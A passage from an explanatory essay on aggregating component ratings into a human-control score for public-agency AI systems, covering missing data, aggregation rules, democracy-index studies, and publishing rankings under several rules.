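If an index builder skips missing ratings, agencies have a reason to withhold bad ones. Filling each gap with the average for similar systems also gives them that reason if agencies with poor appeals processes are the ones that don't report on them.

It is more honest to calculate the score twice, using the lowest and highest possible values for the missing component. If System B's contestability were unknown, its average would lie between 0.40 and 0.73, its geometric mean between 0 and 0.71, and its minimum between 0 and 0.6. These ranges are wide because contestability could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The minimum still has a firm upper limit, since no contestability rating could raise it above 0.6.

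For approval decisions, the lower end is the safer figure, and using it gives the agency a reason to supply the missing rating. Using it in research on trends would be a mistake, because a system would appear to improve whenever somebody filled a gap. The index should also label gaps by their cause. Reversibility may not apply to a system that only displays information, for example, while another rating may be missing because an agency refuses to release its appeals records.

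### Do the conclusions change?

A high correlation between indices is weak evidence about how much the rule matters, because it mostly reflects pairs of cases that every rule orders the same way. A better test is to change only the rule and check whether researchers reach different conclusions.

Gründler and Krieger (2018), in *Machine Learning Indices, Political Institutions, and Economic Development*, ran such a test when studying whether democracy makes countries richer. They built indices for 186 countries, combining the same data on political competition, participation and public debate in several ways. One way used a support vector machine, a machine learning method that learns a rule from example cases instead of applying a fixed formula. Their main estimates use the level of democracy in neighbouring countries to try to isolate democracy's effect. The estimated benefit of democracy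 was notably larger with averages and other conventional rules than with the machine learning method. Changing the definition of democracy affected the estimate much less.

Their explanation is that conventional rules give very autocratic countries scores that are too high and very democratic ones scores that are too low. Suppose becoming a democracy raises a country's income by 20%. If an index shows this change as a rise from 0.05 to 0.95, a researcher will estimate that moving from 0 to 1 raises income by about 22%. If a different rule shows the same change as a rise from 0.25 to 0.75, the estimate becomes 40%. Using neighbouring countries can remove the effect of random errors, but not the effect of squeezing scores into too narrow a range.

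In *Should we care (more) about data aggregation?*, Krieger and Gründler (2022) confirm that the rule significantly affects such estimates. They also find that yes-or-no measures of democracy discard differences between countries, so they give significantly smaller estimates than continuous measures in ordinary regressions. Krieger and Gründler expect the same problems with other social science indices.

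The evidence that the estimates differ is stronger than the evidence that the conventional ones are wrong. The machine learning method needs examples that people have already classified, so its results depend on those classifications. That may be acceptable for democracy, where few people would dispute that Norway belongs at one end of the scale and North Korea at the other. There is no such agreement about which AI systems are under full human control.

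Ozdemir, Sanver and Yazgan (2025), in *Measuring democracy*, study rankings instead of regressions. They compare the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which adds up its indicators, with a Borda count. A Borda count ranks the countries on each component, gives each country a point for every country below it, and adds up the points. For 2006 to 2020, the two rules gave markedly different results, especially among the less democratic countries, where a reader might most want to know whether things were getting worse.

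A Borda count uses only the order of the ratings, so no recoding can change the result. Among the three benefit systems, C gets 5 points and A and B get 2 each. But how A and B rank against each other depends on which other systems are compared. Adding one rated 0.7, 0.7 and 0.05 puts A ahead of B by 5 points to 3, while adding one rated 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 puts B ahead by 5 to 4.

Comparing years two at a time can also give contradictory results. In an example from Welsch, three pollutants are at levels of 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. The second year is rated worse than the first and the third worse than the second, yet the third is rated better than the first. A yearly control score that used this method could show a decline every year but an improvement overall.

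Ozdemir and colleagues propose two axioms for such an index and prove that the sum satisfies only one of them and the Borda count satisfies only the other, so choosing either rule means giving up an axiom.

### Publishing rankings under several rules

When the scales don't support any single rule, Welsch suggests calculating many indices and reporting how often they show an improvement. Builders of a control score could do this in a few steps:

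1. Publish every component rating, with its uncertainty and the scoring guide.
2. Before seeing the results, list the rules, weights and codings that someone could reasonably defend.
3. Recalculate the ranking for each combination, drawing new ratings each time from the range of plausible values and keeping the correlations between errors.
4. Report each system's best and worst rank, and how often it beats each of the others.

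Under the average, the geometric mean and the minimum, benefit system C ranks first or second, A ranks second or third, and B ranks anywhere from first to third. C ranks above A under all three rules, so an official can rely on that result without deciding which rule is best. B's rank depends on the rule, and a reader should know that before quoting it.

The share of indices that show an improvement depends on which rules the builder includes, so Welsch is too generous in describing it as a sort of likelihood. B ranks above A under two of those three rules. Adding the product, which always ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean, would make it three out of four without adding any evidence. The shares are best read as a measure of how much the ranking depends on the builder's choices.

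Listing the rules in advance matters because a builder who chooses afterwards can usually find one that favours a particular system. For the same reason, Gründler and Krieger (2021), in *Using Machine Learning for Measuring Democracy*, value indices that release their underlying data, which lets researchers check whether a finding depends on the aggregation method. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, goes further by providing no single index of democracy in its *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology, Version 10* (2026), which covers 174 countries and 155 indicators.

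A published score also needs a record of how it was produced. Sokolov and colleagues propose a certificate that lists the model and test sample, the component estimates and their covariance, the method, and a deadline for repeating the measurement. In their example, the score is 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847, and the next test is due in ninety days. The system may go ahead if the pass mark is 0.75, but a pass mark of 0.80 lies inside the interval, so the decision would go to a higher authority.
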